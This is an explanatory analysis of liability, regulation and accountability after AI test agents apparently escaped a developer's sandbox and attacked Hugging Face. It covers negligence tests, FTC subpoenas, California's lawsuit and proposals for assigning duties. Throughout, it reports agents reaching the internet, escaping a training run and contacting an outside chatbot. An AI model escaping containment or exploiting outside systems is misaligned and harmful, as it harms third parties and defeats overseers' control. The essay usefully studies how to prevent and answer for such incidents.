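American courts sometimes apply a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a company should have taken a precaution if *p* × *L* > *C*. The formula is the same as in the rule for delaying a release, except that *C* is now the cost of the precaution. Suppose that stopping the cyber tests on 27 June would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and that a break-in elsewhere would cost its victims $20 million. Continuing the tests would then have been careless if the chance of a break-in was above 5%. The staff on call, who had seen some odd activity inside the company's own network, might honestly have put the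 chance lower, but anyone who also knew that agents had reached the internet in May should have put it higher.

The result therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI concedes in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, which would help a victim. Five people told Reuters that staff had taken security concerns to executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Most of those concerns were about the theft of secrets, so they are weaker evidence that anyone foresaw an escape.

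Even a victim with a strong case might not sue. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as staff time on an investigation. Hugging Face also does business with OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, and OpenAI (2026) said the two companies were addressing the incident in partnership. The lack of intent also makes a criminal case difficult, since computer crime laws usually require that someone meant to break in.

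#### Public authorities

Incident-reporting laws were little help. California's SB 53 probably did not cover these events, because it treats a loss of control as critical mainly when someone dies or is injured. Reports under the law also go to the state, not to the victim.

The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents in mid-October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers past incidents, safeguards and marketing, and that the commission plans to question senior executives under oath. The commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices and has done so when companies failed to secure their customers' data. In September its chairman, Andrew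 Ferguson, suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test end up hacking someone, which goes further than negligence law. Courts already apply this standard to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, where whoever sets the charge must pay for the damage even if they were careful.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's two claims are that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that the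 testing is a public nuisance. In Californian law, a public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 such incidents public. The incidents were not all successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. But the gap of more than 50 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise on 16 September to be open about its agents' behaviour even before it had settled how serious a case was. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state.

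California is asking for $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI spends in a day searching its records. A court could count far more, for instance by treating each misled customer as a separate violation. Even so, civil penalties would not pay Hugging Face's costs. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

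By late November no court had ruled on any of this. A parliamentary hearing can put an executive's answers on the public record but cannot award compensation. An independent scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly studied the Hugging Face incident and warned in September that stopping it gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. OpenAI has promised a working group of independent Australian experts, who are to recommend better incident reporting by the end of the year. Their advice could be useful, but OpenAI is organising the group, and its own conduct prompted the group's creation.

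### Quick repairs and late warnings

The companies have a good case that they dealt with these faults faster than an authority could have. OpenAI disclosed its agents' link to the attack a day after discovering it, and published a detailed technical report five weeks later. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed three cases that nobody had accused it of, all within nine days. The Federal Trade Commission sent its demands three months after the attack, and California complained after four months that it still lacked a full list of incidents. An official could hardly have searched 50 petabytes of a company's records sooner than the company did.

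OpenAI's detection has also improved. In the spring and summer, about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the containment of the agents. On 20 September, according to California's complaint as reported by IBTimes UK, the company noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

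The companies' good work began only after someone else had raised the alarm. Hugging Face discovered the July attack, and Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public. Until then, people outside the companies carried a risk they had not accepted and could not reduce, because they did not know about it. Unlike OpenAI's customers, who can read its terms and leave, the Australian government had no choice about a training run on another continent.

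The companies' speed at repairs is a reason to leave that work to them, but it does not excuse late warnings. A developer can send a warning without waiting for an authority to investigate. If OpenAI had followed up what its staff saw in late May and warned Hugging Face, the platform would have had about six weeks to look for exposed credentials and watch for odd behaviour. A warning might not have prevented the attack, since the agents later used flaws that nobody had known about.

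### How nobody ends up answerable

Many people contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and each can truthfully say that it would have failed if somebody else had done better. Researchers set tasks that could not be completed, and other staff gave the agents a shared password. The on-call team let a suspicious run continue. JFrog had not found the flaws in its software, which the agents escaped through. Hugging Face had two flaws of its own, and some of its users had left their credentials where anyone could find them.

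Sharing the blame also weakens each organisation's reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a precaution costing $3 million would prevent a loss of $10 million, and five organisations each expect to pay a fifth of that loss. Each would save $2 million by spending $3 million, so none buys the precaution, even though buying it would leave the five $7 million better off in total.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds a similar problem across the field. Developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about who does what when prevention fails, because whoever pays for preparation shares the benefits with everyone else. Public health and nuclear safety assign such duties in advance. For example, governments have agreed to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, before anyone knows how serious they are.

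A clear division of duties for dangerous tests might look like this.

| Duty | Who holds it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a test with safeguards off | A named manager at the developer | A dated record, with any objections and the answers to them |
| Keeping the environment closed | Whoever runs it, developer or testing firm | The result of an independent attempt to break out |
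| Stopping a run | The staff on call, without asking permission | The time from alarm to stop, in drills and in real cases |
| Warning those affected | The developer, within a fixed time of the first evidence | The dates of the evidence and of the warning |
| Paying for the response | The developer first, recovering a share from others later | Proof of insurance or other funds |

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for naming a person who answers for a decision, because responsibility otherwise gets lost in a committee. The named person could become a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision by what that person knew and how they answered objections, so that a reasonable choice with a bad outcome remains defensible. They also want staff to be able to stop a run without punishment, as workers on a Toyota production line can. Some of those stops would be unnecessary,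 but unlike a break-in, they can be reversed by restarting the test.

Having one party pay first would deal with the problem of the five organisations. Nuclear law in many countries already makes a plant's operator pay for damage outside the plant, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. An AI developer in that position would buy the $3 million precaution or insist that its testing firm buy it. This would be harsh on a developer whose partner was careless, but the developer, unlike an outside victim, can choose its partners and write their contracts.

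Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies all file plans in advance with a public authority, stating what they would do in a given emergency. The authority would check for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it did not follow its plan. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies could protect their bonds by filing vague plans. Still, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July while each held part of the evidence, and they did not put it together for another three days. It would have taken little effort to write a plan listing whom each should call and what to share.
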